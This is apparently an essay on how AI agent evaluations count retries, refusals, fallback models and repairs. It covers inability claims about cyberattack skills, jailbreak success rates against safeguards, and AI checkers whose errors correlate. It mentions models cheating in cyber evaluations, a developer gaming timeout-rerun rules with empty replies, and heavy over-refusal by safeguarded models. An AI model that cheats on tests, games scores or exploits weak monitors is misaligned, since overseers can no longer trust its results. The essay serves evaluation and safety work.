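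A more generous rule would also rerun attempts that ended in a timeout, a failed tool call, or a malformed or empty answer, but still count wrong answers as failures. Some agents often cause these faults themselves, and the rule would give them extra tries. It would be reasonable if the faults came from outside the agent.

Suppose agent C always submits an answer and is right 60% of the time. Agent D is right in 50% of its runs, wrong in 20%, and times out in the other 30%. If a rerun has the same chances as the original run, the scores are:

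| Rule | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout is a failure | 60% | 50% |
| One rerun after a timeout | 60% | 65% |
| Reruns until the agent answers | 60% | 71% |

Over 100 tasks, one round of reruns gives agent D 30 more chances, while agent C gets none for its 40 wrong answers. With unlimited reruns, agent D's score rises to 50/70, the share of its submitted answers that are right. The gain would be smaller if agent D stalled mainly on tasks it can't do. A developer could also exploit the rule by having an agent return an empty reply whenever its answer seemed likely to be wrong.

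Empty replies can also hide refusals. The builder's self-assessment in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) found that the harness reported a refusal as an empty reply and then prompted the model again. An evaluator who reran empty replies from such a harness would unknowingly give the model a second chance to comply.

*PAST-Bench* (2026) applies a stricter rule and scores a crashed or timed-out episode as zero, with no rerun. This removes the evaluator's discretion, but brief network faults then affect some agents more than others. The benchmark runs the same model in several agent programs and leaves each program's own behavior unchanged. Nanobot repeats a failed call to the model up to three times, whereas the benchmark adds no retries for ZeroClaw. A short interruption could therefore make ZeroClaw fail the whole episode. That result is fair in a comparison of complete products, but it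 is weak evidence about the model itself.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build software for a client. After a temporary error, the harness resumes the run from a saved checkpoint and allows at most five automatic retries there before it records a failure. If the grading itself fails, the harness grades the same submission again, so the agent doesn't get a second try at the task.

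Even a careful rule can't always settle who caused a fault. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Grok 4.6 only had to report the status of an order. It asked the simulated customer for a PIN, which the task didn't require, and the simulator invented one. The system rejected the PIN all 18 times the agent tried it. The agent also looked up the order and learned that it had arrived, but kept asking for the PIN until the 600-second limit. The simulator made the first serious error, yet a competent agent would have reported the status it had already found. Kang and colleagues' rule would count the run as a failure, while a rule that reruns every timeout would replace it.

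Snorkel AI, a data company, found that the timeouts of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overwhelmingly followed fragile attempts to write large files through the terminal and poor recovery afterwards. These timeouts belong in the score, even though they can look like bad luck because the work was usually almost right when the agent lost it. A programmer using the agent would lose that work too.

Repeating a doubtful run several times under the same limits would often help. If one agent keeps crashing on a task that others complete, that agent is probably the cause. The repeats can help diagnose the problem without replacing the original result.

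### A longer time limit and a shorter list of tasks

Evaluators can also reduce timeouts and refusals by changing the benchmark. Terminal-Bench's maintainers set the limits for version 4.0 using Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that no longer affected the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the maximum length.

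Eight hours is a sensible limit for testing whether an agent can do a task at all. But a customer who needs the result within an hour will overestimate the agent's usefulness from the score unless the evaluator also reports how long the runs took.

The maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Of those removed, two had become too easy, two had public solutions, two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two caused refusals. Removing a task for every model keeps the comparison fair in one respect, since all models are still tested on the same tasks. But removing tasks that caused refusals also makes models with strict safeguards look more useful. The new version has 66 tasks, according to Kang and colleagues. A model that solves 33 of them scores 50%, but if the two tasks it refused had stayed in, it would have scored 33 out of 68, or 48.5%.

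Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable, and the new version numbers show this. A change in the first digit means evaluators must rerun the agents, for example because the tasks or time limits have changed. A change in the second digit means they need only regrade the old runs, and a change in the third means the old results still stand.

### Claude Fable 5 and the model that answers for it

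Removing a few tasks can't solve the problem when a model refuses a large part of a benchmark and another model answers in its place. Anthropic's *System Card* (9 June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Mythos 5, with certain safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and frontier AI development, and for attempts to copy the model.

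Anthropic's apps automatically pass a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal by default, but they can turn on the same fallback.

The company Vals AI tested Fable 5 with the fallback turned on. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model refused many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity, and that the fallback mainly affected four benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Vals AI also calculated scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Together with Anthropic's own result for Mythos 5, this gives three scores for the same weights:

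| GPQA Diamond score | What answered the questions | Who would get this result |
|---|---|---|
| 94.1% | Mythos 5 | Vetted partners |
| 93.18% | Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering refused questions | Users of Anthropic's apps, and developers who turn on the fallback |
| 55.56% | Fable 5 alone, with refusals counted as failures | Developers who keep the default setting |

The refusals moved Fable 5 from second to 94th on Vals AI's list. As the fallback, Opus 4.8 correctly answered almost 38% of the questions, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share. The same weights score 94% on this test, so the 55.56% is a poor measure of scientific knowledge, but it accurately reflects what a developer would receive without a fallback.

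Vals AI's index fell only from 75.1% to 74.9% when refusals counted as failures. The drop on GPQA Diamond alone would have lowered an average of ten equally weighted tests by 3.8 points, so that benchmark must have little or no weight in the index. A reader who saw only the index would conclude that refusals hardly mattered, but a biologist would find that they mattered a lot.

In coding tasks, the switch can happen in the middle of a run. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic ran each of 89 tasks five times. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's runs, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 took over as the fallback. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did equally well in the other runs, the success rate in the fallback runs must have been almost 18 points lower than Mythos 5's to produce the overall gap of 3.7 points. Anthropic doesn't give a score that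 counts the fallback runs as failures, but such a score could be no higher than 79.1%, the share of runs without a fallback.

Anthropic had also switched to a new harness because the old one produced 2.7 times as many timeouts at one of the higher reasoning settings. Scores from the two harnesses would have differed even with the same model and no refusals.

Other testers found different rates of fallback because they used different tasks and units. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded it in about 8% of the tasks in its index, while Anthropic reported it in fewer than 5% of user sessions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, reported separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. This comparison is fair to all three models, but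 only for the kinds of task that Fable 5 doesn't refuse. Separating the tasks took some work because Anthropic's coding program recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer.

### Later versions of the same pair

The successor, Claude Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September 2026, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both scores, as well as the number of tasks on which a fallback helped. Readers can use these figures to calculate a third score for the tasks that Fable 5.1 completed alone.

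| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Fallback results counted | Fallback counted as failure | Tasks without fallback only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

The three scores are fairly close on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but on SRE Bench the highest is almost four times the lowest, even though all three are calculated correctly from the same 262 results. The 22.9% score mostly reflects the work of the fallback models, which took part in three-quarters of the tasks. The 41.8% score covers only the 67 tasks that the safeguards let through, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. Like the per-protocol scores from clinical trials, it can't be used as the model's success rate on the whole set.

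The overall index again fell only slightly, from 67.9% to 66.9%. Artificial Analysis found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output across its own index. That figure can't be compared directly with the 8% it reported for Fable 5, because one is a share of text and the other a share of tasks.

The effect of the safeguards is easier to see where both configurations have a score. Vellum, a software company, quotes Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the safeguards lowered the score by those five points on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

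A fallback model can also save work that a refusal would lose, and LatchBio recommends turning one on for this reason. On most of the biology benchmarks it ran, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had executed four commands.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the current versions, again, as one underlying model, with strong safeguards in the public configuration. Evaluators therefore still have to decide whether they are testing a model, a product or a pair of models. Mythos is the right configuration for testing what the weights can do. Someone choosing a service should look at Fable's score with the fallback setting they intend to use, and at the share of work the fallback did on similar tasks. That score can go out of date even if the weights don't change, because Anthropic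 can adjust the classifiers at any time.

### Human times that leave out the failures

Evaluators make the same kind of choice when they measure people. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced this measure, METR left out the people who failed and took the geometric mean of the remaining times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

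Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish it, in two, three and four hours, and two give up after eight hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours. The other two would have needed more than eight hours, if they could have finished at all. Counting each of them as eight hours raises the mean to 4.3 hours, which still underestimates how long the group would need.

Leaving out the failures therefore makes a task look shorter. This probably affects long tasks most, because more people fail them. An agent that succeeds at this task half the time would get credit for 2.9 hours of human work, although a typical member of the group would have needed longer. The time horizon then understates the agent's ability relative to that group.

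The comparison also treats failure differently for agents and people. Every failed run lowers the agent's success rate, but the human calculation leaves out people who fail. In the example, the agent's 50% success rate looks poor next to people who all finished in about three hours, but much better once the people who failed are included, because only 60% of people finished.

Times from successful attempts are still useful for some purposes. An employer whose experts rarely fail would learn more from the 2.9 hours than from a figure that included two people who lacked the skills for the job. For other readers, an evaluator can also publish how many people attempted each task, how many succeeded, and how long the others worked before they stopped.

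## Claims that a model is not capable of serious harm

A developer can defend releasing a model by arguing that it lacks the skill to do serious damage, which is called an inability argument in a safety case. The developer reasons that if the model fails tests of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into a company's network, it can't cause harm that requires that skill. The argument is attractive because it doesn't rely on users' good intentions or on safeguards that somebody might get around. In November 2024, UK AISI published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

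Failed tests support the claim that a model can't cause serious harm only if the tests are no harder than a real attack and the failures come from the model's limits rather than the test's. A first-attempt score does poorly on the second condition because it makes each failure final, while a malicious user can start again, keep whichever attempt worked, or fix the step where the agent got stuck. The score therefore makes the model look safer than it is.

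### How many failures an inability claim needs

Suppose a model completes an attack in 3% of its attempts. An evaluator who runs it once will probably see a failure, and one who runs it ten times has a 74% chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who makes 99 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, since the chance that all of them fail is 0.97^99, or 4.9%. Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

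An evaluator can also work backwards from the number of attempts an attacker will make. Suppose the developer wants to claim that an attacker who makes k attempts has at most a 5% chance of success. The success rate per attempt, p, must then be low enough that (1 − p)^k is at least 95%. To show this with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs n failures and no successes, where (1 − p)^n is 5%. Combining the two gives n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or about 58 tests for every attempt the attacker will make.

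| Attacker's attempts | Highest success rate the claim allows | Failed tests needed, with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 0.51% | 585 |
| 100 | 0.051% | about 5,840 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | about 58,400 |

Few evaluators can run thousands of attempts that each last hours. If a developer releases the model to the public and a single successful attack would be a disaster, the number of attempts, k, also has to cover those of all malicious users combined.

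Retrying failed steps can help an attacker far more than starting over. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent has a 90% chance of getting through each one. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.9^32, or 3.4%. If a person saves the agent's progress and lets it retry each failed step once, its chance of getting through each step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the attack rises to 72%. This takes about three retries on average, whereas an attacker who started over after each failure would need 37 attempts to have the same chance of success. The calculation assumes that the attacker can tell when a step has failed and that the failure doesn't prevent the attack from continuing.

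### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models on complete attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

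If the true success rate was about 30%, an evaluator who made one attempt would have had about a 70% chance of concluding that the model couldn't do the task. With three attempts, the chance would still have been about a third.

Of the three other ranges, Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, and Doing Life resembles The Last Ones but adds basic defences such as anti-virus software. The third, Zero Energy, imitates a hardened company network and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find. The table adds results from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and from two AI Security Institute publications, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

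| Model | Range | Full completions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |
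| Claude Mythos 5 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Doing Life | None | Step 21 of 23 at best |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Cooling Tower | None | 2 of 7 milestones |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished attempts | Whole range |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Whole range |

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete a range, but they give only a rough estimate of its success rate. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives an earlier result of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The rise from 3 to 6 completions between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck, since two equally good models with success rates near 50% would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower offers better evidence of improvement, because the first version never completed it. The two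 versions were checkpoints of the same model, so a claim that a model can't do something should name the exact version the evaluator tested.

Average progress through a task is useful evidence when no attempt succeeds. UK AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones only five times at the full budget of 100 million tokens. If all five runs failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. A rate that high would be hard to believe if the runs typically stopped halfway through. But if they stopped two steps from the end, as the best attempts at Doing Life did, one hint from a skilled person might be enough to finish the attack.

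The cause of a failure also matters. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part of Cooling Tower. The AI Security Institute says this doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because its attempts stalled before that part of the test. The result might have been different if someone had helped the model past the office computers.

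The token budget for each attempt can matter as much as the number of attempts. Mythos Preview was still progressing as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected further gains beyond it. In a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. Even after many attempts at the sixth task under the limit, an evaluator could have mistaken a shortage of tokens for a lack of skill.

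### Zero Energy

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models ran with their cyber safeguards off.

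An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. Counting that attempt as a failure would lower the success rate from 100% to 92%, which could matter when comparing reliability. It would not affect an inability claim about Zero Energy, because a single success refutes such a claim.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but that doesn't prove it can't solve the range. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), UK AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The institute also describes the successful models' results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

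In other respects, the test was easier than a real attack. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team watched it. The results therefore refute the claim that these models can't find their own way through a hardened network. They don't establish that either model could break in from outside or evade a security team that was watching. The next version of the test will cover outside entry separately.

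### Attempts and thresholds in developers' reports

Developers count attempts in several ways, even within one document. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports a pass@1 of 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. The model made one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in a browser component, Mythos 5 made five attempts at each flaw and Mythos Preview made three.

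ExploitBench also tested a harness that prompted the model to keep trying in the same conversation if it stopped early. This raised Mythos 5's average from 10.44 to 10.75 of the 16 possible milestones. The small gain suggests that stopping early was not the model's main limitation, but the comparison doesn't cover an attacker who corrects the model's mistakes.

In a test on Firefox, the model had to turn crashes into a working exploit, starting from 50 kinds of crash with five attempts each. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. For an inability claim, the 8.8% is more alarming than it looks. All the attempts had the same goal, so an attacker could choose the most promising crash and ignore the rest. Even at an average rate of 8.8%, 33 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of success. (The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these were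 not complete attacks on Firefox.)

Choosing among targets has the same effect. In another test, Mythos 5 had to find and exploit new flaws in open-source software, starting from about 830 entry points. It reached the most serious grade, full control of a program's execution, on 13 of them. That 1.6% success rate would be poor for a coding assistant, but an attacker who doesn't care which program has the flaw could use any of the 13.

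*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, mixes two kinds of score. The model's average success rate was 59% on one set of attack scenarios, while on another set it solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once". The second figure is a form of pass@k, so it should be reported with the number of attempts. The model solved none of Irregular's hardest group of challenges, but as with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, that result shows only that the model failed within the test's budget.

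Developers often base the thresholds for how they treat a model on what it "can" do, without specifying how often it must succeed. A model in Anthropic's higher cyber-risk tier can carry out operations completely autonomously, develop new attack methods and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier, where models still depend on people to complete large operations. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", OpenAI's top cyber threshold. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, describes this threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step guidance. According to Thesis9, one of OpenAI's criteria is whether a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on such a system.

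If a threshold is defined by what a model "can" do, one success in 100 attempts would literally meet it. METR used a different standard when it assessed whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research, and considered the model probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. A model that did this once in 100 attempts would be unreliable, so a low first-attempt score is relevant evidence under that standard.

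METR's tests were too easy to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic instead based its conclusion mainly on everyday use, in which the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and on the pace of the company's own progress. This evidence has fewer of the limits of a short test, but staff who use a model for ordinary work may not discover everything it can do.

### Safeguards and the number of tries

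Once a model has shown a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards will keep users from accessing it. That claim also depends on the number of attempts. If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, they are 99.9% effective against a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 63%.

Anthropic's tests of the safeguards on Fable 5 show why the type of attempt matters as well. In a public competition on very similar safeguards, two of about 100,000 attempts (0.002%) succeeded, each on a single task. An automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns per run got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. The two rates are compatible because the 5% counts tasks, each of which the attacker could pursue at length, while the 0.002% counts individual attempts. Those attempts averaged well under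 a minute of human effort, based on Anthropic's estimate of about 1,000 hours in total, and the participants couldn't automate their work on a large scale.

Time can be a better measure of attackers' effort than the number of attempts when they learn from each failure. Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. UK AISI's testers got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. If a claim includes the hours spent, the attackers' expertise and the size of the task, readers can judge whether a real attacker would have more time or expertise.

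### How many attempts an attacker would have

The calculation with 99 attempts assumes that an attacker can repeat an attack freely, which real attackers often can't do. A developer could also object that a large k makes every model look dangerous. Evaluators can address this by setting an attempt budget that limits the number of attempts, the size of each one and the help available between them.

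Cost is the weakest reason to limit cyber tests to a few attempts. The Decoder reports that one attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 100 attempts would cost between $119 and $8,500, which a criminal group could afford. An evaluator who needed 5,840 clean tests at $85 each would pay almost $500,000. These prices therefore support a budget of hundreds of attempts for well-funded attackers, and thousands with the cheapest models. Cost would justify a budget of only a few attempts if each one used up scarce laboratory materials and weeks of skilled work.

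Detection is a better objection. The AI Security Institute notes that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the defenders notice a failed one and shut the attacker out for good. If the attacker keeps going until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p at 3% and d at 20%, the attacker has a 13% chance of breaking in and makes only four or five attempts on average. A budget of four or five attempts is reasonable for a claim about one well-defended company. But an attacker who would accept any of 20 such companies has a 94% chance of breaking into at least one, provided the companies don't warn one another. Defenders also can't detect failed attempts on a private copy of their software, so a test of finding software flaws needs a larger budget, limited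 by cost rather than detection.

Some attacks can't be repeated, for instance because the opportunity lasts one night or the target repairs its systems after the first failure. A budget of one live attempt is appropriate for these. The attacker may still rehearse on a copy, so the live attempt should start from whatever the rehearsals produced. Repetition also helps less when every attempt fails at the same obstacle. The formula for independent attempts then overstates what 99 identical attempts would achieve, which is a reason to diagnose the failures and try different approaches.

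An attacker who can't check a model's answers reliably may not know which attempt worked. This hardly matters for a break-in, where the attacker can see whether they got the secret file, but it matters a great deal for written instructions that a novice can't judge. If 3% of a model's answers are right, and the novice accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, only 23% of the accepted answers are right. The evaluator should set the number of attempts to the number of answers the person can check in practice, and score the answer that person would select instead of giving credit for any right answer among 100.

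Finally, a large k can make luck look like skill. A program that guesses four-digit codes at random has one chance in 10,000 each time, yet its pass@30,000 is 95%. If the target permits 30,000 guesses, the harm is real, but the model adds nothing beyond what a simple guessing program can do. Evaluators can detect this by giving such a program the same number of guesses. They can also check whether a success repeats under changed conditions. ExploitBench replays each exploit under several random arrangements of the computer's memory, so an exploit with a lucky address written into its code won't pass.

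The objection about luck supports allowing only a few attempts on tests with short, guessable answers. It is much weaker for a cyber range with 32 linked steps, where random guesses would almost never complete the chain. Even there, someone has to read the record of a rare success to check for cheating. The UK AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Allowing more attempts also gives a model more chances to find a flaw in the test.

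## Claims that an agent is dependable enough to deploy

Including repairs can make a claim that an agent is dependable look stronger than it is, just as leaving out retries can for a claim that an agent is unable to do a task. Repaired outcomes show how often tasks ended well in the test, but they support a claim about deployment only if repairs will work as well there.

### What a repaired score assumes

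A repair prevents harm only under four conditions:

- A person or a program notices the failure.
- The repair is available when the failure happens.
- The repair works.
- The repair comes before the harm.

A test can easily meet all four conditions. The grader detects every failure, a reviewer is available, and $40 sent to the wrong simulated person can be recovered because it is never spent.

Let f be the share of tasks on which the agent makes a harmful mistake, d the share of those mistakes that somebody notices, r the share of noticed mistakes that an available repair can put right, and h the chance that the harm comes first. Repair then prevents harm from a share d × r × (1 − h) of the mistakes, so the residual harm rate is

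f(1 − d r (1 − h))

Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong person in 10% of conversations, and 95% of repairs succeed. In the test, reviewers see every mistake (d = 1) and always act in time (h = 0), so the harm rate is 0.5%. In the shop, staff notice 70% of the wrong payments, and in 20% of those cases the recipient has already spent the money. The harm rate there is 4.7%, more than nine times as high, even though the agent is the same and the reviewers are equally skilled.

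| Change to the shop | Residual harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Every attempted repair succeeds | 4.4% |
| The shop holds payments, so no harm comes before the repair | 3.4% |
| Staff notice every mistake | 2.4% |
| The agent makes half as many mistakes | 2.3% |
| Repairs are available only eight hours a day | 8.2% |

Better repairs hardly help here, because staff never see 30% of the mistakes. Those alone cause harm in 3% of conversations.

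The formula counts every mistake equally, so it understates the danger if the mistakes that are hardest to notice also do the most damage. It also assumes that reviewers never introduce errors. If they wrongly reversed 1% of the correct refunds, they would add 0.9 percentage points to the harm rate.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes as the agent

A shop that can't afford to have staff read every conversation might use a second model to look for the agent's mistakes. This works poorly if the second model tends to be wrong about the same things as the agent.

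Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared wrong answers as correct.

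Using a checker from another company removes only a little of this overlap. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers, by about two percentage points on these questions and about seven on another set. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

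Recent models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

If two judges are each wrong on 8% of the pairs and err independently, both are wrong on 0.64%, and the second catches 92% of the first one's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8%, and the second catches only about 40%. If the refund agent's checker also caught only 40% of mistakes, the shop's harm rate would be 7.0%. That 40% is only illustrative, because choosing between two responses is a different job from supervising refunds.

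Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. The three frontier judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and a panel of ten weaker judges is equivalent to about 3.5.

Using the same model for both jobs is probably a disadvantage, but it is less clear how large a one. Two small judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models in that comparison averaged 0.24. But judges from the same model family were more alike than judges from different families on one dataset and less alike on another, and frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as three of Google's Gemini models were with one another.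 Using a different model therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Some tasks are hard for everyone, which is one reason separate attempts can fail together. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss having separate teams write programs for the same job in the hope that the programs will fail on different inputs. Such programs do fail together, partly because one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult. Suppose 90% of inputs never cause a failure and the other 10% defeat each program half the time. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs, and both fail on 2.5%. That is ten times the 0.25% expected if the failures were independent, even though neither team influenced the other.

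A weaker model can make a more independent checker. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of small open-weight judges correlated at only 0.07 with those of frontier judges. By the same rough calculation, a small judge that is right 66% of the time would catch about 55% of a frontier judge's errors, but it would also object to about a third of its correct decisions.

Even a different type of checker may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models as graders, and reports that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. A software rule that blocks refunds to any account but the requester's would not depend on a model's judgement, though it would stop only misdirected refunds.

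The agent can also flag its own doubtful work. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task, then measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate, and it has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It has generally improved on τ-bench's customer-service tasks but not on GAIA's research tasks, where some of the newest models are worse. A checker needs discrimination because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the checker decide which tasks to check.

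### Patching the agent and running the same cases again

Developers also repair the agent itself. Suppose a test of 1,000 conversations produces 20 wrong payments. The developer studies them, changes the agent's instructions or its harness, and reruns the same conversations. This time there are no wrong payments.

Very different agents could produce the clean second run. The original agent might have had two faults, each affecting 1% of conversations. The test would almost certainly have revealed both, and fixing them would have solved the problem. Or the agent might have had 200 faults, each affecting one conversation in 10,000. The test would then have revealed about 19 of them. Even if every fix worked, the remaining 181 would cause wrong payments in 1.8% of new conversations, down only slightly from 2%.

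The causes of the original failures help distinguish these agents. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of causes that appeared exactly once by the number of conversations, which gives a rough failure rate from causes that haven't appeared yet. It is close to zero for the agent with two common faults and about 1.8% for the one with 200 rare faults.

A patch may also fit the wording of the test too closely. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents handled 96.9% of tasks as first written but only 88.1% after Gupta reworded them, added distracting details and inserted corrections. The test used only 20 tasks, and its models were already old, but Rabanser and colleagues found that many newer agents are also sensitive to rephrased instructions. A developer who reruns the surname cases should therefore add new ones with different names, orders and phrasing.

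The patch can also do damage elsewhere, as edits did in He's experiments, and rerunning only the failed cases can't reveal that damage. Littlewood and Strigini call the increase in unreliability that a bad fix could cause "unbounded".

### How defence engineers count failures they have fixed

Military engineers have argued for decades about how to treat failures that have been fixed. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), the US Department of Defense calls its usual procedure "test, analyze, and fix". Engineers test a system, find the cause of each failure, change the design, and test again to confirm the fix and look for new faults.

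The department's standard model of this process builds on work by Crow in 1974. It gives the failure rate after a total testing time T as

λ(T) = μβT^(β−1)

where μ sets the scale and β describes the progress. If β is below 1, failures become rarer as testing continues, and if β is above 1, they become more frequent.

Data in Littlewood and Strigini's paper show how slowly testing can improve reliability. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, a command-and-control system had an estimated average time to the next failure of 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. Almost 12 times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. A rough fit of Crow's model to those two points gives a β of 0.48, so halving the failure rate takes almost four times as much total testing. Progress slows because frequent faults show up early and each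 later fix removes a rarer one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

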